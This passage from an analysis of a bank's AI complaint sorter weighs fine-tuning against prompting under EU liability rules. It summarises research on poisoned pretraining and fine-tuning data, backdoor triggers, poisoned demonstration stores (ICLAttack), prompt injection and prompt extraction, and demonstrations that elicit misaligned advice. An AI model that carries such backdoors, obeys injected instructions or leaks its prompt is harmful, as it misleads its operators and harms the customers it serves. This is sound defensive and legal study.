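A poisoned pretraining set could well be such a risk, because the assessment has to cover risks that stem from a model's development. Injection fits more naturally under the adversarial testing. But these duties are owed to the public authorities and concern large-scale harm. They don't entitle the bank to an unpoisoned model, and a few hundred misplaced complaints would hardly count as a risk to the Union.

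### Whether fine-tuning or prompting makes a company a provider

A company that changes somebody else's model may take on the duties of a model provider. The EU AI Act does not specify when that happens, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the European Commission proposed a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under this test, the company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation to make the change as a sign of this.

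The bank's fine-tuning comes nowhere near that. For many large language models, the guidelines estimate computation as

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose version F started from a model with 520 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens. The bank's 10,000 complaints average 300 tokens each, and the bank trains the model on them three times, for a total of 9 million tokens.

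original training: 6 × 520 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵

the bank's fine-tuning: 6 × 520 billion × 9 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹

The bank would have to do about 400,000 times as much training to reach a third of the original training. Even a company that passed that threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

The amount of computation is generally a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed, but a poor guide to the danger of poisoning. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, and training on so few takes almost no computation. But the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could treat a small but dangerous change differently. They also note that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, it may matter who controls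 the weights. The developer might then count as having modified the model.

Writing a prompt shouldn't make the bank a model provider. For most models, the guidelines count the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, and a prompt doesn't update them. This is an inference from the definition, and the guidelines are not binding.

A prompt can make a company the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a prompt template to have a general-purpose system rank job applicants by their CVs. The company doesn't change the system itself but still becomes a provider, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The paper was written for a series that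 had support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, but it states that the views are Schnurr's own.

Schnurr finds other cases less clear. If a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, it is hard to say whether anyone has changed its purpose. He also thinks Article 25 is badly suited to cases where an agent drifts into a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. For systems that are already high-risk, he says the changes that may require a new assessment include revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

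A developer's terms and advertising also affect its responsibility. A system's original provider normally has to help whoever turns it into a high-risk system, including by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. But according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't rely on an exclusion if its examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Its system would then be high-risk from the start. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, when separate guidance on Article 25 was still in preparation.

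### Standards outside the Act

The British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks particular to AI and assigns security work by role. Its "developers" include organisations that adapt a model, so the bank would be a developer of version F. "System operators" run the system, and "data custodians" control access to data and its integrity. Developers who train on public data should record where they got it, because poisoning may be discovered only after training, if at all. Operators should keep logs that allow an investigation. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification later in 2025 and then into a European standard, and both keep the division by role.

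The US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks and defences but doesn't assign the defences to particular companies. Neither document makes anyone liable for harm, though a court could use them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Who pays after harm

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It counts software as a product, including cloud software, and treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the previous rules unless somebody substantially modifies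 them (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

Under these provisions, an attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and a security weakness can be a defect. When a faulty component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both can be liable for the full amount, and whichever one pays may then seek compensation from the other. A company that develops software for its own use counts as the software's manufacturer. The bank could therefore be liable for either version of its sorter, and the model's developer could be liable as the maker of a component.

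The claimant still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the damage, which would be very hard with a backdoor if courts offered no help. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules matter most for poisoning, because the evidence may be in training data that only the developer has.

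A company can also escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer could argue this about a well-hidden backdoor in a very large model, though each new scanner weakens the argument. It would be much harder to argue about injection, because Greshake and colleagues described that attack publicly in 2023.

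The maker of a component can also argue in its defence that the defect came from the design of the product around it. If a deployer lets a model both read strangers' emails and move money without approval, the developer can argue that the deployer's design was at fault. This defence doesn't cover poison that was already in the model when the deployer received it.

The Directive's exclusions matter more to the bank. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Its recitals give "pure economic loss" as an example of harm that doesn't trigger liability by itself. Suppose an injected email makes an assistant delete a woman's family photographs. She could claim the cost of recovering them, though she may have no financial loss if she can restore them from a backup for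 free. A bank customer who only loses money while his complaint waits has no such claim. The bank has none either, because the Directive compensates people, not companies. Both would have to rely on contracts or national law.

The Directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. If the bank built version F on a poisoned adapter that a hobbyist had shared, the bank could be liable for the defect but would have no claim against the hobbyist under these rules.

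No court or regulator appears to have published a decision dividing the loss from either attack between a developer and a deployer. We can therefore only guess how judges will apply these provisions, including how much resistance to injection they will decide the public is "entitled to expect".

### Contracts, bounties and published rates

Companies that rent out software commonly limit their liability to business customers, often to an amount based on the fees the customer pays. If the bank's contract has such a limit, the bank could recover only a small part of its losses from the developer, even after proving that the model was poisoned. The Directive doesn't let companies use such terms against an injured person, but the terms can determine which of two businesses ultimately bears the loss.

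A contract can also leave it unclear which safeguards the customer gets. VentureBeat reports that single attempts to hijack Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. The lower figure is for Anthropic's own products. A company that connects to the model through the programming interface, as the bank would for version P, gets it without those safeguards and has to supply its own. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them.

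The developers' disclosures in spring 2026 were hard to compare:

| Developer | What it published on injection |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success rates for tool use, coding, operating a screen and browsing |
| OpenAI | One score for resistance to known attacks through connected services |
| Google | A claim of greater resistance in Gemini 3, with no figure |
| Meta | A test of its separate safeguards, which cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% |

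OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor at coding. Companies that publish more will sometimes look worse than those that publish nothing, which gives developers a reason to withhold results unless buyers or regulators demand them.

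Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, also vary by company. VentureBeat's comparison lists a week-long bounty for injections at Anthropic. It lists a bounty on biological risks at OpenAI but none on injection, and VentureBeat found none at Google or Meta.

Neither practice works well for poisoning. An outsider would have to poison the real data and wait for the release to demonstrate an attack on a commercial model's pretraining, and companies are unlikely to invite that. A developer also can't publish a success rate for poison it hasn't found. It can say how it selects and checks its data, and the Act already requires a public summary of what a general-purpose model was trained on. That summary would help a bank judge the sources, but it wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents.

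### The bank's sorter under these rules

If the bank puts its sorter into service in the EU in late December 2026, the sorter will probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the high-risk areas, and sorting complaints into two queues isn't much like any of them. The AI Act Service Desk confirms that the Act imposes no duties for systems outside its risk categories. The bank's contracts and the financial rules on handling complaints still apply.

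A customer reports missing money, the sorter labels his message routine, and the loss grows while he waits. He will most likely turn to the bank, since he has no contract with anyone else involved. The bank's options then depend on which attack was used.

| Attack | Who could best have prevented it | Relevant AI Act duty in December 2026 | Where the bank can look for its money |
|---|---|---|---|
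| An employee relabels complaints for version F | The bank | None on the sorter | The employee |
| A stranger poisons the general model behind version P | The model's developer | The developer's, if the model has systemic risk | The developer, if the contract allows it and the bank can prove the cause |
| An outsider's email gets version P to copy its wrong label to other complaints | The bank, with help from the developer | The developer's adversarial testing, but nothing on the sorter | The sender, if anyone can find him |
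| Someone puts false cases in version P's store | The bank | None on the sorter | Whoever planted them |

The bank bears most of the loss in practice, even when only the developer could have prevented the attack. A stranger who poisons web pages is unlikely to be found or to be able to pay, and the developer will cite its contract to avoid liability.

If the bank wrote a new prompt to use the same general model to judge loan applications, then from December 2027 it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to take appropriate measures against both attacks. It would need the developer's help with the training data, and Article 25 would require the two companies to agree on that help in writing.

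### Whether developers or deployers should pay

An old idea in the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. This makes a strong case for holding developers liable for harm from poisoned general-purpose models. Developers choose the training data and control the weights, so one company's checks can protect thousands of customers. A developer that can pass the whole loss on to its customers has less reason to pay for checks that nobody outside the company can see.

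Strict liability would sometimes punish a developer that had done all it could, because nobody yet knows how to find every backdoor. But somebody has to bear the loss, and a developer can spread it over all its customers through its prices. Strict liability is harder to justify for small companies and for people who release models free of charge.

For injection, the case for holding deployers liable is stronger. The safeguards that David C of the NCSC recommends are mostly choices about the system around the model. The developer of a general model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to sort complaints or to send payments, but the deployer does and can remove the permissions that would let an attack do serious harm. A developer that was liable for every customer's design would probably restrict the model or raise prices for careful customers to cover the mistakes of careless ones.

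A deployer can choose a model's permissions well only if it knows how easily the model can be fooled. A small firm can't run tests like Anthropic's, and most developers gave it no comparable figures in 2026. It would be fair for developers to pay for the harm when they hide or misstate a known weakness, and for deployers to bear the loss when they had good figures and still gave the model dangerous permissions.

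The same rule applies to fine-tuning. Whoever assembled the training set is responsible, because they were in the best position to check it. In version F that is the bank, unless it bought the labels from a supplier that had promised to check them.

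## What changes when a task is specified in the prompt instead of by fine-tuning

Version P needs no labelled complaints for training, so the bank can avoid responsibility for a training set by choosing it. But this choice replaces some places to attack with others, because version P reads the bank's policy and 16 past cases every time it sorts a complaint, and someone could tamper with either.

### What the exchange leaves in place

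| Where an attacker could put text | Version F | Version P |
|---|---|---|
| The general model's pretraining data | Exposed | Exposed |
| The developer's own fine-tuning data | Exposed | Exposed |
| The bank's 10,000 labelled complaints | Exposed | Not used |
| The written policy in the prompt | Not used | Exposed |
| The store of past cases | Not used | Exposed |
| The complaint itself | Exposed | Exposed |

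Whether a task is specified in the prompt or by fine-tuning, it relies on a general model and inherits any poison in that model. The poison may not need a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) put invented chats into 0.1% of their pretraining data. In these chats the assistant always preferred one product to another, or always gave the same wrong answer to a factual comparison. After two stages of clean training, the models still tended to give the planted answers on questions that the poison had not contained. The models had at most 7 billion weights and were trained on about 5% of the data in a full training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial model.

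Prompting doesn't remove the risk of poisoned fine-tuning data either, because the developer has also fine-tuned the general model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons examples of a single task in a set that covers many, such as summarising and question answering. This attacker can't change the original weights or see anyone's system prompt. If the developer's set included examples of sorting customer messages, the attacker could target that task, and version P might inherit the poisoned behaviour. The bank couldn't check the developer's set for poisoned examples, as it could with its own.

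### How many systems rely on prompts

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents and survey answers about 86 deployed systems. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights. Five fine-tuned on sample answers, three of them only for some clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Four of the five that fine-tuned also used off-the-shelf models in the same system, so they were exposed to both context-time manipulation and training-data poisoning.

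The paper's 70% figure comes from those 20 interviews. The teams were not a random sample, because the researchers began with their own professional contacts. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 85%. The researchers collected the data between April and November 2025 and warn against treating the figures as fixed. The result still suggests that prompting is common among organisations with working agents.

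The teams preferred prompts because fine-tuning takes a lot of work and would have to be repeated whenever they changed models. Prompts can also break with a new model, and at least one team kept an old model running alongside the new one for that reason. A team that does this also keeps the old model's resistance to injection, which may be weaker than the new model's. Security doesn't seem to have been the reason for choosing prompts. Pan and colleagues found that the teams put quality and correctness first and got most of their security from limits on what the agent could do.

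In the survey, people wrote 79% of the system prompts by hand, sometimes with help from a language model. About half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens. If a complaint averages 300 tokens, version P's 16 demonstrations take up 4,800 tokens, so many of these systems probably have few or no worked examples in the system prompt. A poisoned store of examples would not affect them, although they may still read documents and emails from strangers.

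### The same text as an example and as a document

Text in the context can affect a model very differently depending on how the software presents it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* using emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow bad behavior and then gives bad answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw emergent misalignment after fine-tuning and later found that examples in a prompt could also cause it.

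Liu and colleagues compared two layouts of the same eight answers, which gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. In one, each answer followed its original question, as a demonstration of how the assistant replies. In the other, the answers appeared without the questions, as extracts from documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 questions, many on other subjects, and had a second model score each reply for harmfulness and coherence. They repeated the test with ten different sets of eight answers for each subject.

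On Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the rate of misaligned replies was 30.0 percentage points higher with the demonstrations than with the documents for finance, and 31.6 points higher for sports. The rate with documents stayed below 1%. In one case, a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off the user's social support to force them to adapt when it had read the demonstrations, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community when it had read the same advice in documents.

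Further tests suggest that the model gives misaligned replies only when it treats the text as behaviour to continue. When the researchers asked it to continue in the style of the harmful finance documents, misaligned replies rose from zero to 68.0%. The same request with harmless documents of similar length did not have this effect.

Not every model behaved this way. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none. When Grok was instructed to continue the pattern, 35.2% of its replies were misaligned if the finance advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, but fewer than 2% were if the advice appeared as tool output.

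For version P, this suggests that a false case in the store could do more damage than the same words in a complaint, because the software presents past cases as behaviour to copy. The evidence is indirect, since Liu and colleagues measured harmful attitudes, not wrong labels. They also found a partial defence for material that the model only needs to read. Their attacks telling the model to continue the harmful pattern worked in 40.0% to 56.2% of trials. After they added a system message marking the block as untrusted evidence, none of 105 trials succeeded in any of the four conditions. The bank could put such a message around the complaint, but not around the demonstrations, because version P needs to follow those to do its job.

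### False cases among the demonstrations

ICLAttack, a method from 2024, uses demonstrations to imitate a backdoor. The attacker adds a few examples that all contain a trigger phrase and carry the label he wants. In the bank's case, four of the 16 examples might contain the trigger phrase and be labeled "urgent", while the other 12 are correct. Version P would then sort ordinary complaints properly but mark any that contain the phrase as urgent.

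*ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested ICLAttack on many models, along with a defence that adds more correct demonstrations. The table gives the results for classifying short texts as positive or negative. Attack success is how often the model gave the attacker's label to texts from the other class that contained the trigger. Accuracy is measured on texts without the trigger.

| Model | Attack success, before and after defence | Accuracy, before and after defence |
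|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 100% → 76.4% | 87.6% → 68.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.5% → 38.4% | 90.0% → 85.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.6% → 17.2% | 94.7% → 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9% → 3.7% | 95.4% → 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% → 3.9% | 98.4% → 98.3% |

The attack nearly always worked on the older open models but rarely on the two commercial ones. Part of the 7.2% for GPT-4o may be ordinary error, because the model also misjudged 1.6% of texts without a trigger. The attack succeeded 11.8% of the time when GPT-4o sorted news by subject. None of these models is current. A newer one might resist the attack better, or it might be more vulnerable because it learns more readily from the examples it gets.

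Ren and colleagues explain the defence by supposing that the model infers two rules from the prompt, the real task and the attacker's. Let R be the weight that it gives to the real task divided by the weight that it gives to the attack. Under their assumptions,

chance that the attack succeeds ≤ 1 / (1 + R)

R grows with each correct example and shrinks with each false one. Suppose R is 1, so that the limit is 50%, and each extra correct case multiplies R by 1.5. Six more cases would raise R to about 11.4 and lower the limit to about 8%. (The 1.5 is invented, and the results for OPT-66B show that extra examples don't always help that much.)

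Clean data gave much less protection in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, where a backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned examples in a large dataset as in a small one. The bank could therefore find it easier to dilute false demonstrations than poisoned training examples. It would need to draw the extra demonstrations from a separate set of cases that it trusts, since the poisoned store might supply more false ones.

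### Getting a model to reveal its prompt

In most studies, poisoning and context-time manipulation have different goals, so their success rates are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues gave both the same goal, to make a model repeat the text in its context. An attacker might do this to steal a company's private instructions.

For the poisoning attack, researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) came from chats where the user's message ended with a trigger and the assistant repeated the message word for word. For the prompt-based attack, they gave unpoisoned models a handwritten request from earlier research. They then measured how much of the original text the models reproduced, taking the best result when they sampled several replies.

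In the models with more than a billion parameters, the backdoor revealed more than the handwritten request did, and the gap grew with repeated attempts. In the smallest model, with 604 million parameters, the handwritten request did slightly better.

This doesn't make poisoning the better choice for a thief, who would have to get 100 million tokens into a training set and still need access to the finished model to send the trigger. A handwritten request needs only that access. The thief could also improve the request after each failure, which this comparison did not test. The models are small and date from 2024, but the problem persists, and *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) proposes new defences.

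Version P could leak more than version F, because its prompt contains the bank's policy. A customer who knew exactly what the bank counts as urgent could write his complaint to match. But the sorter returns only a label, and only to staff, so the customer can't receive the policy as long as the bank's software rejects any other output. If the model ran in a chat window on the bank's website instead, he could ask it for the policy.

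### Whether fine-tuning protects against injection

The bank would have another reason to fine-tune if doing so also made the sorter harder to manipulate. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) argued that models obey injected instructions partly because developers train them to follow instructions in general. They therefore took a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on a single task.

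In Jatmo, an ordinary assistant model receives a task instruction with a set of harmless inputs and writes an answer to each. A base model is then trained on these inputs and answers, without the instruction, and in use it receives only the input. If the task is labeling emails, an email that says to ignore earlier instructions should have little effect, because the model has learned only to label emails.

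Researchers fine-tuned a specialised model for each of seven tasks, using 400 or fewer training examples per task. The best prompt injections succeeded on average 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was given the task in its prompt, and less than 0.5% of the time against the specialised models. The quality of the specialised models' answers was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

The test favoured Jatmo in two ways. The researchers had picked ten of the 13 injections for each task because they worked well against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and nobody had adapted those ten to the specialised models. An attack also counted as successful only if the model's whole output was the single word the attacker wanted. This strict rule made little difference on one task, where the researchers read the outputs and found only four partial successes in 3,900 attempts.

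Two years later, Suri and McCrae (*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2025) tried a stronger attack that automatically mixed and varied injections. They trained three base models with the Jatmo method to summarise product reviews, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same data for comparison.

| Model | Average attack success | Overlap with reference summaries |
|---|---|---|
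| Qwen1.5-0.5B, from a base model | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, from a base model | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, from a base model | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, already trained to follow instructions | 100% | 0.88 |

The last row matters most to the bank. Fine-tuning a model that already followed instructions gave no visible protection, as Piet and colleagues had expected. If the bank builds version F on such a model, it can't assume that the sorter will ignore instructions in complaints.

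The specialised models resisted better but also wrote worse summaries, so some of their resistance may have come from lack of ability. Suri and McCrae suggest that better models are generally easier to hijack, but four models are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The overlap score is also biased towards GPT-3.5-Turbo, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries. The study used one task and 72 prompts for each of two attack goals, so the percentages are rough.

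Later work has mostly tried to make general models resistant to prompt injection instead of narrowing them to one task. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)*, present two training methods for this, SecAlign and *StruQ* (2024), both of which a planted backdoor got past. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes similar training for Google's Gemini, as one of several layers of defence. In *RAISED* (2026), a frozen copy of the model works from a clean record of an agent's task, and a second copy learns to give the same output when the record also contains injections.

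Version P gets this kind of protection from the developer without any work by the bank. Version F may start with it too, but the bank's own fine-tuning could weaken it, so the bank would have to retest the model afterwards.

### A model of the bank's exposure

We can compare the risks using a simple model with invented numbers. An attacker sends m = 2,000 complaints that he wants marked urgent. With probability a = 1%, someone has planted a backdoor in version F through its training set, and the attacker knows and uses the trigger. In that case, the backdoor works on a share s = 90% of his complaints.

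expected errors from the backdoor = m × a × s = 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 18

Version P has no such training set, but each complaint has a probability p of manipulating it through the context.

expected errors at p = 0.2%: 2,000 × 0.002 = 4

expected errors at p = 2%: 2,000 × 0.02 = 40

Both values of p are within the range of single-attempt rates measured on 2026 models, although those tests did not involve sorting complaints. Version P does better than version F at the lower value of p and worse at the higher one.

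Version F also reads the complaints, so it needs an injection rate of its own. Call the two rates p(P) and p(F). If the backdoor is present, it works with probability s, and when it doesn't work an injection still might. Version F's total error rate is then

p(F) + a × s × (1 − p(F))

The versions make the same expected number of errors when this equals p(P). Because p(F) is small, the last factor is close to 1, which leaves

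p(P) − p(F) ≈ a × s = 0.9%

The comparison doesn't depend on the number of complaints, or on poison in the general model if both versions use the same one. Version F is safer on average only if fine-tuning lowers the injection rate by more than 0.9 percentage points. If version F's rate is 0.2%, for example, version P's would have to be above 1.1%. If fine-tuning doesn't lower the rate at all, as with GPT-3.5-Turbo in Suri and McCrae's test, version F has the same injection risk as version P, plus the backdoor risk.

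Two versions can make the same number of errors on average but have very different outcomes. Suppose p(F) is zero and p(P) is 0.9%, so that each version makes 18 errors on average. Version F has a 99% chance of making none and a 1% chance of making about 1,800. If the attempts are independent, version P has about a 95% chance of making between 10 and 26. If the bank receives a million complaints a year and a fifth of them are urgent, 1,800 false urgent complaints would add more than three days' worth of urgent work and delay the real cases.

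But the attempts are probably correlated. In the extreme case, there is a 0.9% chance that the attacker's wording works on version P every time, and otherwise it never works. Version P would then have a 0.9% chance of making 2,000 errors, so its errors would be as unevenly distributed as the backdoor's.

The number of errors also depends on how soon staff notice the attack. If they stop any attack after 50 false urgent cases, Version F makes 50 errors in its bad case, or 0.5 on average. Version P, with independent attempts, still makes about 18, which is too few to alert staff. Staff are likely to notice false urgent cases because they read those the same day. An attack that sends complaints to the routine queue could run much longer, so the full 1,800 errors would be more realistic.

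### Adding a poisoned store

The calculation has so far left out version P's past cases. Suppose there is a probability b = 1% that someone has planted false cases with a trigger phrase in the store. Suppose also that, if so, t = 50% of the attacker's 2,000 complaints get the wrong label, which requires the software to draw the false cases and the model to follow them.

expected errors from the store = m × b × t = 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10

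| Source of error | Chance that it is present | Errors if present | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in version F | 1% | 1,800 | 18 |
| Injection into version P at 0.2% | Certain | About 4 | 4 |
| Injection into version P at 2% | Certain | About 40 | 40 |
| False cases in version P's store | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

With the store included, the averages are equal when

p(P) − p(F) ≈ a × s − b × t = 0.9% − 0.5% = 0.4%

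Version P now also has a rare bad case, with about 1,000 errors. The probabilities a and b may be related, because a dishonest employee could tamper with whichever version the bank chose.

If the false cases had no trigger and made honest reports of missing money look routine, the same arithmetic would apply to 2,000 of those reports, and the attacker would not have to send anything.

### When each design is safer

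The bank's choice depends partly on how far it trusts its labels. If it buys labelled complaints from a supplier or uses a public dataset, a may be well above 1%, which favours version P. But filling the store with those same complaints would bring the problem back. Version P's main advantage is that it can work with as few as 16 examples, which one person could check carefully in an afternoon, unlike 10,000. A fixed set of checked demonstrations would be safer than a large store that grows every day, though perhaps less accurate on unusual complaints.

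If anyone can send the sorter text, the injection rate matters more, and a narrow model trained from a base model has an advantage. If only staff can write the input, few people can try an injection, so version P's extra exposure matters little. About half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey mainly served an organisation's own employees. Restricting use to employees reduces the number of hostile users, but it doesn't prevent injections through outside emails or web pages that the agents read on the employees' behalf.

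In both designs, the harm a wrong answer can do depends on what the system is allowed to do. A sorter whose software accepts only "urgent" or "routine" can misplace a complaint but can't send money, whatever instructions an email contains. If the bank let version P issue refunds, a single successful injection could be expensive, even if the average success rate were low. A backdoored version F with the same power could approve 1,800 false refunds before anyone checked the accounts. To issue refunds safely, either version would need limits on the amount and a person to approve large payments. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used such controls, including read-only access and human approval at critical steps.

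The bank gets its complaints from strangers, but its own staff write the labels and the sorter can only choose a queue. This favours version F if the bank trains it from a base model and the result is accurate enough. Piet and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers increasingly offered only models trained to follow instructions. If the bank has to start from one of those, version P with a fixed set of checked demonstrations is probably safer, because ordinary fine-tuning would add a training set to protect without reliably making the sorter harder to fool.
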